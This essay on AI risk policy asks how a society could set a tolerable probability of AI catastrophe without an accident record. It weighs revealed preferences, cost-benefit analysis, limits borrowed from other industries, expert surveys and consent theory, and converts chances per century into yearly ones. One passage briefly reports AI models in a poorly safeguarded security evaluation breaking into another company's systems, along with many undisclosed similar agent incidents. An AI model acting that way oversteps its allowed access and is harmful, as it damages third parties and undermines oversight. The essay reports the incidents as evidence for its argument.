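# Sources for a Society's AI Risk Tolerance in the Absence of an Accident Record

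## What a risk tolerance is and why an accident record matters

A risk tolerance is the probability and severity of harm that a society is prepared to accept from an activity. Every society has tolerances for flying, driving and living downwind of a chemical plant, though it has written down only some of them. Aviation and nuclear power regulators express theirs as numbers, which they chose with decades of accidents and near misses to look back on.

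Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, has no such history. These systems have done harm, some of it serious, but they have not caused a catastrophe, and decisions about them cannot wait for one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would count as intolerable. Setting a threshold requires a number, or at least a substitute for one, and it has to come from somewhere other than accident statistics. The six obvious sources are the mass adoption of AI, cost-benefit calculation, opinion polls, the limits that other industries use, the statements of experts and AI developers, and deliberative panels, in which lay people hear evidence and discuss it before giving a judgement.

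### The basic terms, with one example

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) apply this definition to AI.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a risk tolerance with a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The probability is a number, but the severity is only a description. Campos and colleagues would prefer numbers for both (less than X% chance of Y million dollars of damage per year), but they accept the looser form for now because full quantification is so hard.

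Suppose analysts study the model, the likely attackers and the grid's defences, and conclude that the chance of such an attack is 4% a year. Their conclusion is a risk estimate, a judgement of how likely the harm is.

A risk threshold turns a tolerance into a limit that people can compare with an estimate. Koessler and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, but the numbers can differ. Because estimates can be wrong, a regulator with a tolerance of 10% might set the threshold at 5%. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for such a safety margin, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often leave it out. The regulator also has to divide the tolerance among developers, since it covers all AI systems together. If each of five developers could run a 10% risk, and the five risks were independent,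 the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 41%. To hold the total at 10%, each developer could run a risk of only about 2%. If a developer's estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again.

Most AI developers instead use a capability threshold, which is a limit stated in terms of what an AI system can do. It doesn't measure how much risk that ability brings. For the power grid, the threshold might be "the model can break into a well-defended industrial network without human help." The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes this as the most common type in developers' safety frameworks. Developers use it because they can test what a model does far more easily than they can work out the yearly chance of a blackout. But that chance also depends on how many attackers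 get access to the model, how determined they are and how good the defences are. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores only as inputs to a risk calculation.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for as long as risk estimates remain unreliable. Somebody still has to choose the level of risk at the start. A developer that skips this step still has a risk tolerance, but an unstated one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published policies, gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance and pointed out that each of its capability thresholds was already an implicit tolerance.

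### Why an estimate cannot supply a tolerance

People easily confuse an estimate of a risk with a tolerance for it, and much of the public argument about AI risk does this. Two officials may agree that the chance of an attack on the grid is 4% a year but disagree about whether that is acceptable. Or they may agree on a limit of 10% but disagree about whether the actual chance is 4% or 40%. Better data can settle the second disagreement but not the first, because what is acceptable depends on what people gain from the model, who would suffer in a blackout, what the safeguards cost, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain.

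Continued AI development shows that society tolerates the estimated risk only if the people who bear that risk knew about it and could have stopped it. People often miss this condition when they conclude that society must tolerate a 5% chance of disaster because experts estimate that chance and development continues.

There is also a practical reason to keep the risk limit separate from the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable after they have estimated it. Setting the limit beforehand removes that temptation but creates another, which is to understate the risk so that it falls within the limit.

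### What an accident record is good for

Regulators in older industries use accident records for three things, the most obvious of which is measuring risk. They divide the number of failures by the hours flown or the years of operation to get a failure rate. Investigations of each failure show engineers which faults lead to which outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum says that aviation's limits rest on "empirical data and well-understood failure modes", and that frontier AI lacks comparable historical data.

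An accident record also shows how the public reacts to failures of known size. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. Such reactions are evidence about tolerance as well as risk, though they are imperfect evidence because people respond to dread and distrust, not just to death tolls. There is no comparable evidence for AI, because nobody has seen how a public reacts to an AI catastrophe.

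The remaining use of an accident record is to check whether an industry is keeping to its limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite an international standard on risk assessment that stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. Even a lax limit can take decades to check this way. A government that adopted the 10% tolerance for attacks on infrastructure would need 29 consecutive years without such an attack before it could say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the yearly chance was below 10%. To check much stricter limits, an industry needs either many machines running at once, as aviation has, or a trusted model of how its failures happen.

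### What AI has instead

AI has a long and growing list of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By September 2026 its numbering had reached 1697. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries added between May and July. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political influence operations (25), false citations and similar failures in formal records (19), and robotaxis and other physical machines (18). Incidents short of a catastrophe can still be serious. One entry concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part.

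The list cannot serve as an accident record, partly because its contents depend so heavily on who is looking. Atherton warns against reading its clusters as frequencies, since the batch contains many entries from Kosovo because Atherton searched the Kosovo press. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases from news reports and shows about 17,048 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the list. Judgements of severity also vary. When two expert reviewers rated the harm in the same ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

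Some incidents stay hidden until someone checks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with too few safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then searched their own records and found similar incidents that nobody had noticed or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). By late September, the count of such incidents had reached tens of thousands, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm, according to an Axios report that the AI critic Gary Marcus relayed (2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*).

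Numbers like these are not enough on their own to determine the chance of something worse. Suppose that 20,000 episodes happen in a year, all alike and independent, and none becomes a catastrophe. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance that any single episode becomes a catastrophe is below about 1 in 6,700. But if another 20,000 happen the next year, the chance that at least one becomes a catastrophe could still be as high as 95%. That figure is the same for 200 or two million episodes a year, because a year without a catastrophe is only one year of evidence, however many small things went wrong in it.

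No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and statisticians disagree about how to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the frequentist, who takes probabilities from observed frequencies and may put the chance of such an event at zero, with the Bayesian, who starts from a prior (a probability held before seeing the data) and ends up above zero. With so little data, the Bayesian's estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. If we count four years since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a Bayesian who began by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would now put next year's chance of catastrophe at one in six. Another, who began at 1% and held that view as firmly as if it rested on a century of observation, would now put it at 0.96%.

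Incident data is still useful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, recommends using it to build a first version of a risk model and to test the model against past events. Koessler and colleagues want more data on near misses and small-scale harm for similar reasons. In the power-grid example, incident reports could show how often attackers use AI to get into a network. Estimating whether the grid then fails, and for how long, would still require modelling and expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so governments can act too early on weak evidence or wait too long for it to improve.

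### How safe is safe enough?

Even someone who knew the exact chance of an AI catastrophe would still have to decide how high a chance to accept. Researchers have argued over this kind of decision since the late 1960s, usually under the heading "how safe is safe enough?" One camp, which began with the engineer Chauncey Starr, looks at people's behaviour. On this view, if millions of people drive, they have shown what risk they will bear for the convenience. Economists call this a revealed preference. The other camp, led by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, asks people directly and so collects expressed preferences. People live with the consequences of what they do, but they may choose in ignorance or for want of an alternative. Surveys can cover risks that nobody has yet lived through, but people can answer them without facing any consequences. The dispute rests on a distinction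 that also matters for AI, between accepted risks, which people in fact live with, and acceptable risks, which they have good reason to live with.

Regulators have been less philosophical. Koessler and colleagues, reviewing practice in several industries, name three main ways of finding an acceptable level:

- Revealed preferences. Some regulators have looked at the risk people take in common activities such as driving.
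- Copying other industries. Most regulators appear to have reviewed limits already in use elsewhere and adopted them, which may be why so many have the same figure for the risk to an individual.
- Cost-benefit analysis. Few have done this systematically. Shipping is the notable exception.

The first two depend on an accident record, though it may be someone else's. We can infer from driving what risks people accept only because governments count road deaths, and a borrowed limit comes from an industry that could test it against experience. Cost-benefit analysis depends on the record least, since in principle one can ask what chance of a given harm a given benefit would justify without knowing the actual chance. Koessler and colleagues think AI may require this approach because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. In practice, though, even shipping regulators took their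 ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, partly because aviation had good statistics.

### The test question

Polls, expert statements and deliberative panels add three more possible sources to the three on the regulators' list. We can compare all six by using each to answer the same question: what yearly probability of human extinction caused by AI is tolerable? Smaller catastrophes may well be more likely, but asking about extinction fixes the severity, so only the probability remains to be decided. Extinction is also the case in which an accident record can never help, because nobody would survive to use it.

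The answers come in different units. Aviation states its limits per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year, while people who talk about AI often give a chance "by 2100". If P is the chance over n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

From the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 is 74 years, so a 1% chance by 2100 comes to about 1.4 in 10,000 a year. Dividing by 74 gives nearly the same result when the chance is small, but goes astray when it is large:

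| Chance by 2100 | Yearly chance, per 10,000 | Simple division by 74, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| 10% | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 93.2 | 67.6 |

In the other direction, a limit of one in a million a year adds up to about 0.007% by 2100.

A constant yearly risk is a simplifying assumption. If the whole 1% falls in the next ten years, the risk is about 10 in 10,000 a year for that decade and zero afterwards, which would exceed a limit of 1.4 in 10,000 in each of those years. Limits per model also need converting to yearly figures. If developers release twenty models a year and the risks are independent, a 1 in 10,000 chance for each release becomes about 20 in 10,000 a year. A conditional estimate, such as a 10% chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence, can't be converted to a yearly figure until somebody also estimates how likely the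 condition is, and when it would be met.

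## What would make a source legitimate

A source can offer evidence of what risks people are willing to bear, authority to decide for them, or just convenience. A poll offers evidence, but the pollster has no authority to turn the result into a limit. A parliament can set a limit even if it does not know what risks people would accept. Aviation's limits are convenient for AI policy because they are already published, but the people who set them were not considering AI.

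A source has a legitimate claim to set the tolerance only if it provides good evidence of what the people at risk would bear and a body with authority over the matter adopts the result. Convenience is not enough, though it counts for a lot when there are so few options. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve developers less than 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A number from another industry at least gives people something definite to criticise.

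### Accepted, acceptable and tolerable risk

A risk that people accept may still be unacceptable. A family that unknowingly lives beside a leaking chemical store has accepted the risk only in the sense that it hasn't moved away. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) reports that most proposed thresholds for a risk of death too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, but describes these only as levels that people seem to accept.

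Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), HSE defines a risk as tolerable if people are willing to live with it to secure certain benefits and are confident that someone is controlling it properly. They don't regard it as negligible, and they expect it to be reduced further where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is.

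Tolerance in this sense depends on conditions. If inspections stop, a risk can become intolerable before anyone has shown that its probability has risen. This matters when borrowing a figure from another industry, because people who tolerate a 1 in 100,000 risk from a closely regulated reactor have not agreed to the same risk from an AI system that nobody inspects.

### Consent or good outcomes?

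Philosophers disagree about what makes it right to impose a risk on other people. On one view, good outcomes are enough. In the version common in risk analysis, which Hansson describes, imposing a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. If that is right, a competent analyst could work out a society's tolerance for AI risk without anyone's permission.

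A good argument for this rule is that chance variations largely even out over many cases. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, a government that follows the rule will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year. But this argument doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once. Hansson makes the same point about nuclear war. Another argument for the rule is that anyone whose choices under uncertainty are consistent in certain ways must be maximising the expected value of something. That argument doesn't need repeated cases, but it applies to one person's choices and leaves open whether one person's gain can make up for another's danger.

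Hansson mainly objects to this trading between people. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory and only one repairman can stop it, but he has a 90% chance of dying if the manager sends him in. If the manager vents the gas, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, which means about ten deaths. Under the rule, the manager has to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. Many people would send him anyway, but most of them would first want to know whether he had agreed to go, which makes no difference under the rule.

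The rival view puts consent first. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, calls the consent of the people affected the most promising way to justify centralised decisions that impose risks. But a literal requirement of universal consent would forbid almost everything, because any resident of a town could stop all the others from driving, and they could stop that resident from heating a house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". MacLean agrees that large numbers of people can't actually consent.

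One way to judge legitimacy is to ask what reasonable people would agree to. MacLean describes three models of consent, each able to justify more than the last but also more controversial. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) also builds on the idea of the "reasonable person". But reasonable people handle uncertainty differently. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability might accept a large benefit that carries a one in a million chance of extinction, while someone who always guards against the worst case would refuse it. Hansson concludes that nobody has yet shown how people with such different rules could reach agreement.

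Hansson starts his own reply from a right not to have others put you at risk, and then looks for exceptions. Allowing only risks that bring a greater benefit to the person exposed would be too strict, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's driving. Letting people impose the same risk on each other solves that case, because the pedestrian may drive too. But it doesn't cover people who breathe the fumes of a factory whose products they never buy, while people elsewhere breathe the fumes from making the things they do buy. Hansson therefore lets people exchange different risks across society. Because one class could then end up with most of the danger and another with most of the benefits, he adds a fairness condition. Nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

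Hansson's rule would allow traffic and much of industry. Whether it would allow a given risk of extinction from AI depends on who gets the benefits and whether they are worth the risk to each person, including people who never use AI. It doesn't specify who should make that judgement. There are also other candidates. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine principles from the literature. One is that a risk is acceptable to the extent that someone can reverse, repair or compensate for the harm, which nobody could do after an extinction. Van de Poel doubts that a formula can combine such principles and recommends deliberating about them together.

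### Five tests

Unanimous consent is out of reach, but a source can come more or less close to it. We can judge how close by asking five questions:

- Inclusion: do the people exposed to the risk have a say, including non-users, children, foreigners and future people?
- Information: did they know about the risk?
- Real choice: could they have refused it?
- Relevance: did they judge this risk or a different one?
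- Independence: does the answer come from people who do not profit from it?

Even someone who thinks good outcomes are enough to make a source legitimate has reason to ask most of these questions, because an ignorant or self-interested source is likely to misjudge the outcomes.

The people who bear a risk should be included because they have the most to lose if somebody else misjudges it. Fischhoff argues that nobody should settle whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed. HSE wrote its guidance on the principle that the final judgement belongs to the people who have to bear the risk and not to experts alone. Some standard business methods start instead with the organisation taking the risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe one called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability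 or long-term goals. By that measure, the worst outcome for an AI developer is going out of business, no matter how many other people its product kills.

Extinction threatens everybody, so nearly every source leaves out some of the people at risk. A referendum in the United States would exclude about 96% of the world's population. Parents can speak for children, though not always well. Future people are harder to include, because nobody can ask them, and philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything. A rule made on their behalf may be the best available substitute. HSE records that British nuclear policy has always been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today. For the same reason, regulators declined to discount future deaths the way accountants discount future money.

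People also can't agree to a risk they have never heard of. In medicine, a doctor explains the dangers of an operation and the patient decides. Asveld (2006) asks how far that practice can carry over to technology in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*. One difference is that a surgeon can often quote death rates from thousands of earlier operations, and nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe.

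How much people need to know about the actual risk depends on the source. If we infer a tolerance from their behaviour, they must have had a fair idea of the risk, or we learn nothing about what they would knowingly bear. But people can state a limit without knowing the actual risk, just as they can set a budget for a car before they see any prices. They still need to understand the harm, the benefits and the size of the numbers. To help its readers with the numbers, HSE explained that a pound of sugar contains about a million grains, so 1 in a million is the chance of picking out one particular grain.

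Information is hardest to provide when the experts don't understand the risk either. Hansson observes that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A single best estimate would therefore mislead them, so they need to hear how widely the estimates vary and why.

Real choice matters because people may go along with a risk either because they accept it or because they have no alternative. HSE notes that people do not choose to take on major industrial risks, and that they want these risks to be far lower than the ones they do choose. It also suggests that society might demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which it can decline, than from something like a freak tide in London, which it can't.

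Often people could refuse, but only with serious consequences for themselves. An office worker who objects to AI could resign. A country could ban frontier AI, but it might fall behind rivals that carried on, and it would still face any risk of extinction from their systems. Neither is strictly forced to go along, but refusing is so damaging that going along is only weak evidence of consent. Individuals cannot refuse a risk of extinction at all, since giving up chatbots makes nobody noticeably safer from it. Only a collective decision could reduce that risk, so for the test question, real choice means a realistic chance to influence such a decision.

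A source can include everyone, inform them and let them refuse, and still concern the wrong risk. Residents who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills rather than AI. HSE warns that a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year from one hazard does not mean the same thing to everyone as the same chance from another. It mentions a suggestion that people tolerated the thought of sudden death from electricity at home, which killed about 40 people a year in Britain, more readily than the thought of something insidious, such as poisoning. Fischhoff adds that a risk should not be judged apart from the benefits of the technology. Official studies may also be too narrow. According to the US National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, they often leave out fairness, prevention and rights, and disputes follow.

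No two risks are identical, so relevance is a matter of degree. If a country's citizens had agreed on a limit for the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic that kills everyone, the harm would be the same as in the test question, and just as involuntary. But virus research and AI offer different benefits, and people who would accept a chance of 1 in a million for one might insist on 1 in 100 million for the other. The laboratory limit would be a better guide than a limit for car accidents, but someone would still have to argue that it should apply to AI.

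Independence guards against bias from people who gain from a particular answer. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that food and drug manufacturers aren't allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety, and they see little reason to exempt AI. The law can help protect independence. When HSE wrote its guidance, industry nominated some members of the commission that oversaw it, but a statute barred the commission from instructing HSE in any particular licensing case.

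Many of the people who know the most about frontier AI systems work for the developers or depend on their money. Newman and colleagues say that even cross-industry initiatives may not be independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of their funding. Other people would gain from a very strict limit, such as competitors of the leading companies and workers whose jobs AI threatens. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people who know the subject, so it is more practical to let interested parties give evidence but keep them out of the decision.

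### Who adopts the number

A source that did well on all five tests would still have no authority of its own. HSE concluded its guidance by leaving Parliament and the public, not regulators, to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. It reasoned that major risks redistribute large benefits and costs, and that a democracy settles such matters through public discussion, representative institutions and the law.

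An accountable body can enforce a limit, revise it when the evidence changes, and depart from what the source suggests as long as it explains why. If the limit is wrong, voters can punish the politicians responsible. A poll or a panel of citizens offers none of this. Extinction poses a special problem because no existing body answers to everyone who would die. Governments could agree on a limit by treaty, which would cover more people than any national law, but people who can't vote their government out would still have little say.

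### What AI experts think

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put many of these questions to experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and the University of Oxford. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and 117 to 131 people responded to each statement about who should set thresholds, on what basis, and what could go wrong.

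The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds scored 1.54, the second-highest agreement in the whole survey. The experts also largely agreed that companies may play down their risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). Their views on who should set thresholds fit these worries:

| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
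| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The stakeholder panels in this question would bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected groups, so they differ from panels of citizens chosen by lot. The experts supported input from AI companies (1.12) as long as the companies didn't decide alone. They also wanted input from the people most affected (1.04) and, less strongly, from the public (0.66). Some experts worried that lay people know too little about the technology to contribute much. Academic and research institutions got the highest score for input (1.43), though about a quarter of the participants were academics.

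The experts were much less enthusiastic about any particular way of justifying a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59, all between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". With about 130 answers to each statement, these differences are far too small to rank the three. The experts agreed more strongly, at 0.82, that limits from other industries might not apply to AI.

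People's preferences scored −0.02, but the statement the experts rated covered only preferences revealed in everyday activities such as driving. The experts were not asked whether a threshold should rest on polls or on people's use of AI itself, so the low score is weak evidence of what they think about asking the public directly. The score for expert opinion also calls for some caution, because experts were judging whether surveys of experts should set the limit.

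Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, partly because the sample was small and partly because a survey about thresholds may imply that thresholds are a good idea. They also ran an online consultation that was open to anyone, but only 45 people took part, several of them well-known AI researchers. Still, the surveyed experts agreed strongly that thresholds should rest on explicit arguments (1.42), while no option for where a risk threshold should come from reached even half that score.

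## Adoption as a sign of acceptance

More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, as Contractor and Reyes note in a study of how AI affects learning. It is tempting to conclude that the public has already made up its mind about the risks of AI and that nobody needs to ask it for a number. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. People use AI in vast numbers.
2. They know that it carries risks.
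3. People who knowingly use a risky product show that its benefits outweigh its risks for them.
4. So society accepts the risks of AI.

The idea that adoption shows acceptance is much older than chatbots. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price*, a 1977 article about dangerous work, argues that most of us dislike risking injury or death but consciously do so for the benefits. Taxi drivers at the time had twice the risk of a fatal accident that truck drivers had, and people still took the job. With AI, people seem to assume this argument more often than they defend it. The argument is worth testing properly because, if it worked, it would be the easiest way to find a society's risk tolerance.

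### How Starr read tolerances from accident statistics

Starr turned the idea into a method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He held that society has arrived at acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology "empirically by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If cars kill too many people for the convenience they bring, people drive less or governments require seat belts until the balance is about right. Anyone who measures the risks and benefits at that point can learn what society accepts.

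Starr began with deaths. For each activity, he divided the number of deaths by the hours people spent exposed to the danger, which gave a risk per person per hour. He then put a yearly dollar value on the benefit. For activities that people choose, such as hunting or skiing, he used what the average participant spent. For those they can hardly avoid, such as electric power, he used the contribution to the average person's income. Finally, he plotted risk against benefit, drew one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones, and looked for patterns. He found three:

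- People seem willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that brings twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous.
- People seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. As more Americans took to driving, for example, its risk per hour fell and then levelled off slightly below that of disease.

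The method assumes that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to guide decisions about the future. Starr stated both assumptions openly.

### What happened when others redid the sums

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and could not reproduce his results. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, not the cube. The involuntary curve had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit assigned to it. The other three gave roughly a sixth power. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. Because the two fitted curves cross, the ratio between them is not fixed, and the thousandfold gap does not hold as a general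 rule.

Starr had also found that miners' accident rates rose with the cube of their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for the work and only part for the danger. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $3.00. Under Starr's relation, the second mine would have about 1.7 times the accident rate of the first. But if a safe job pays $2.00, miners at the second mine get twice as much for the danger ($1.00 instead of $0.50), so risk is roughly proportional to danger pay. Otway and Cohen found such a relation when they subtracted $2.00 from the actual wages.

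The estimates of benefit were no more reliable. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the sales of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries and got about $100, but they did not insist that either figure was right. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in the benefit produces a thousandfold difference in the acceptable risk.

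Otway and Cohen also doubted that people took up driving because it had become safe enough. Disposable income rose about fourfold while the share of Americans travelling by car rose about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car. Otway and Cohen added that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, but that other people had quoted the results without them.

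Even with a perfect fit, analyses like Starr's would still assume that "whatever is, is right", as Fischhoff says in *Risk*, a guide to public controversies over hazards. If advertising, monopoly or a weak job market has shaped what people do today, a limit based on their behaviour carries those faults into future policy. Fischhoff also points out that people accept options that come with risks, not risks on their own. The same person may take a dangerous job in a poor town and refuse it in a rich one. In 1978 he and several colleagues answered Starr by asking people directly what they would accept.

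### The inputs that AI lacks

Nobody could place the risk of an AI catastrophe on Starr's chart, because there are no deaths from one to count. Entering zero would make AI look so safe that it could become much more dangerous and still seem acceptable.

The hours of exposure are also a problem. A skier is exposed to the risk of skiing only while on the slopes, but everyone is exposed to any risk of extinction from AI for all 8,760 hours of the year, including people who have never used a chatbot. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1.6 in 100 million per person per hour. However, that figure comes from a forecast, and Starr's method requires a count of actual deaths.

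Starr measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by what people spend on it, but many people use AI for free. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg questioned this measure in an undated *Note on Starr's analysis*. He reasoned that the value of an activity should equal its cost in money plus whatever cost people attach to its risk, and he saw no logical basis for Starr's apparent assumption that the two costs go together. A free chatbot costs its users no money, but we can't infer from this what cost they attach to its risk.

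It is also unclear whether AI belongs on Starr's voluntary or involuntary curve. Fischhoff reports that both experts and lay people disagree about whether commercial aviation, handguns and home appliances are voluntary risks. Flying may be voluntary for a tourist but required of a sales manager. People usually choose to use a chatbot, but they don't choose to live in a world where companies build frontier AI. If Starr's thousandfold gap between the curves were sound, using the voluntary curve for extinction risk would set the limit 1,000 times too high.

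Finally, the balance that Starr describes takes time to reach. Governments had most of a century to learn from car crashes, but ChatGPT has been available for only four years. An extinction would also leave no one to make corrections.

Starr did propose one number that could answer the test question. For nuclear power, he recommended capping each person's annual chance of death at about 1 in 10,000, to match the risks of routine living, as Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recount in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Since extinction kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. Taken literally, Starr's limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or about 0.7% by 2100. Unlike extinction, however, routine risks kill people separately and leave a society that can count the deaths and change its rules.

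Khlaaf and Myers West draw a different lesson from Starr. He thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure a risk, and that letting them also decide how much risk is acceptable was a mark of autocracy. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have now taken over that decision, citing a supposed arms race with China as the reason to adopt AI quickly and worry less about safety limits. Their main concern is military AI, where the people in danger are often not the users, so adoption reveals even less about what those people would accept. They are right that Starr wanted society to set the tolerance, but his 1969 method fits that principle badly because it lets engineers infer the tolerance from accident statistics without consulting the public.

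Without Starr's inputs, an analyst cannot calculate society's risk tolerance from adoption alone. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. Each could conclude from the same 900 million users that society tolerates the risk in their own forecast. If the second analyst raised the forecast to 40%, society's tolerance would appear to double, although nobody had changed their behavior.

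### Who uses AI and what they know

Many people use AI, but far fewer use it daily. In March 2026, only 27% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. In a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American adults, 69% used AI to some degree, but just 16% used it daily and 20% used it only rarely. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide are about 11% of the people an extinction would kill. Counting users of other AI products would raise that share but still leave out infants, most of the very poor and everyone not yet born.

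What users know is harder to establish. Most know that AI makes mistakes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% of respondents thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. But users may not know how the technology works. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) asked 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but on average they got 49% of the statements right, about the same as the 50% expected from random guessing.

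These users could look up the basics, but not the chance of a catastrophe. Otway and Cohen similarly complained that Starr's data showed how dangerous each activity was but not how dangerous people believed it to be. With AI, we don't know the real risk, and for most users we have no sign that they had a particular level of risk in mind.

### One user among a billion

Even if every user knew the risk exactly, we could not infer from their use that they accept it, as a simple calculation shows.

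Suppose AI has a billion users and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Economists use the value of a statistical life to price small changes in a person's chance of dying. If that value is $10 million, each user's own risk of death has an expected cost of 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, which is far more than most people would pay for a chatbot.

But the user can't get rid of that danger by closing an account. If all billion users contribute equally to the risk, each causes a billionth of it. A billionth of $100,000 is a hundredth of a cent. A perfectly informed and selfish person will therefore go on using AI if it is worth more than a hundredth of a cent to them. If the total risk were 50%, the personal stake would rise to $5 million, but their own use would account for only half a cent of it. The same people would use the same products in both cases, so we can't tell from their use whether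 they would tolerate a risk of 1%, 50% or zero.

The same person could sensibly vote to stop AI. If AI is worth $20,000 to someone over a lifetime, they have good reason to use it, because that is much more than a hundredth of a cent. They also have good reason to support a ban that would remove the danger, because $20,000 is much less than $100,000. The two choices are consistent because they have different consequences.

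The calculation changes if users care about other people. At $100,000 for each of 8.3 billion people, the whole danger comes to $830 trillion, and one user's billionth of that is $830,000. Someone who cared about strangers as much as about themselves, and who believed that their own use made this much difference, would stop. But people who care a great deal about extinction may keep their subscriptions if they think developers would carry on without them. A defender of the argument therefore can't conclude from continued use that people don't think the risk is very high or don't mind it.

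In these ways, adopting AI differs from skiing or smoking, where the person who chooses bears most of the danger and can end it by stopping. Most of the voluntary activities Starr studied were like this.

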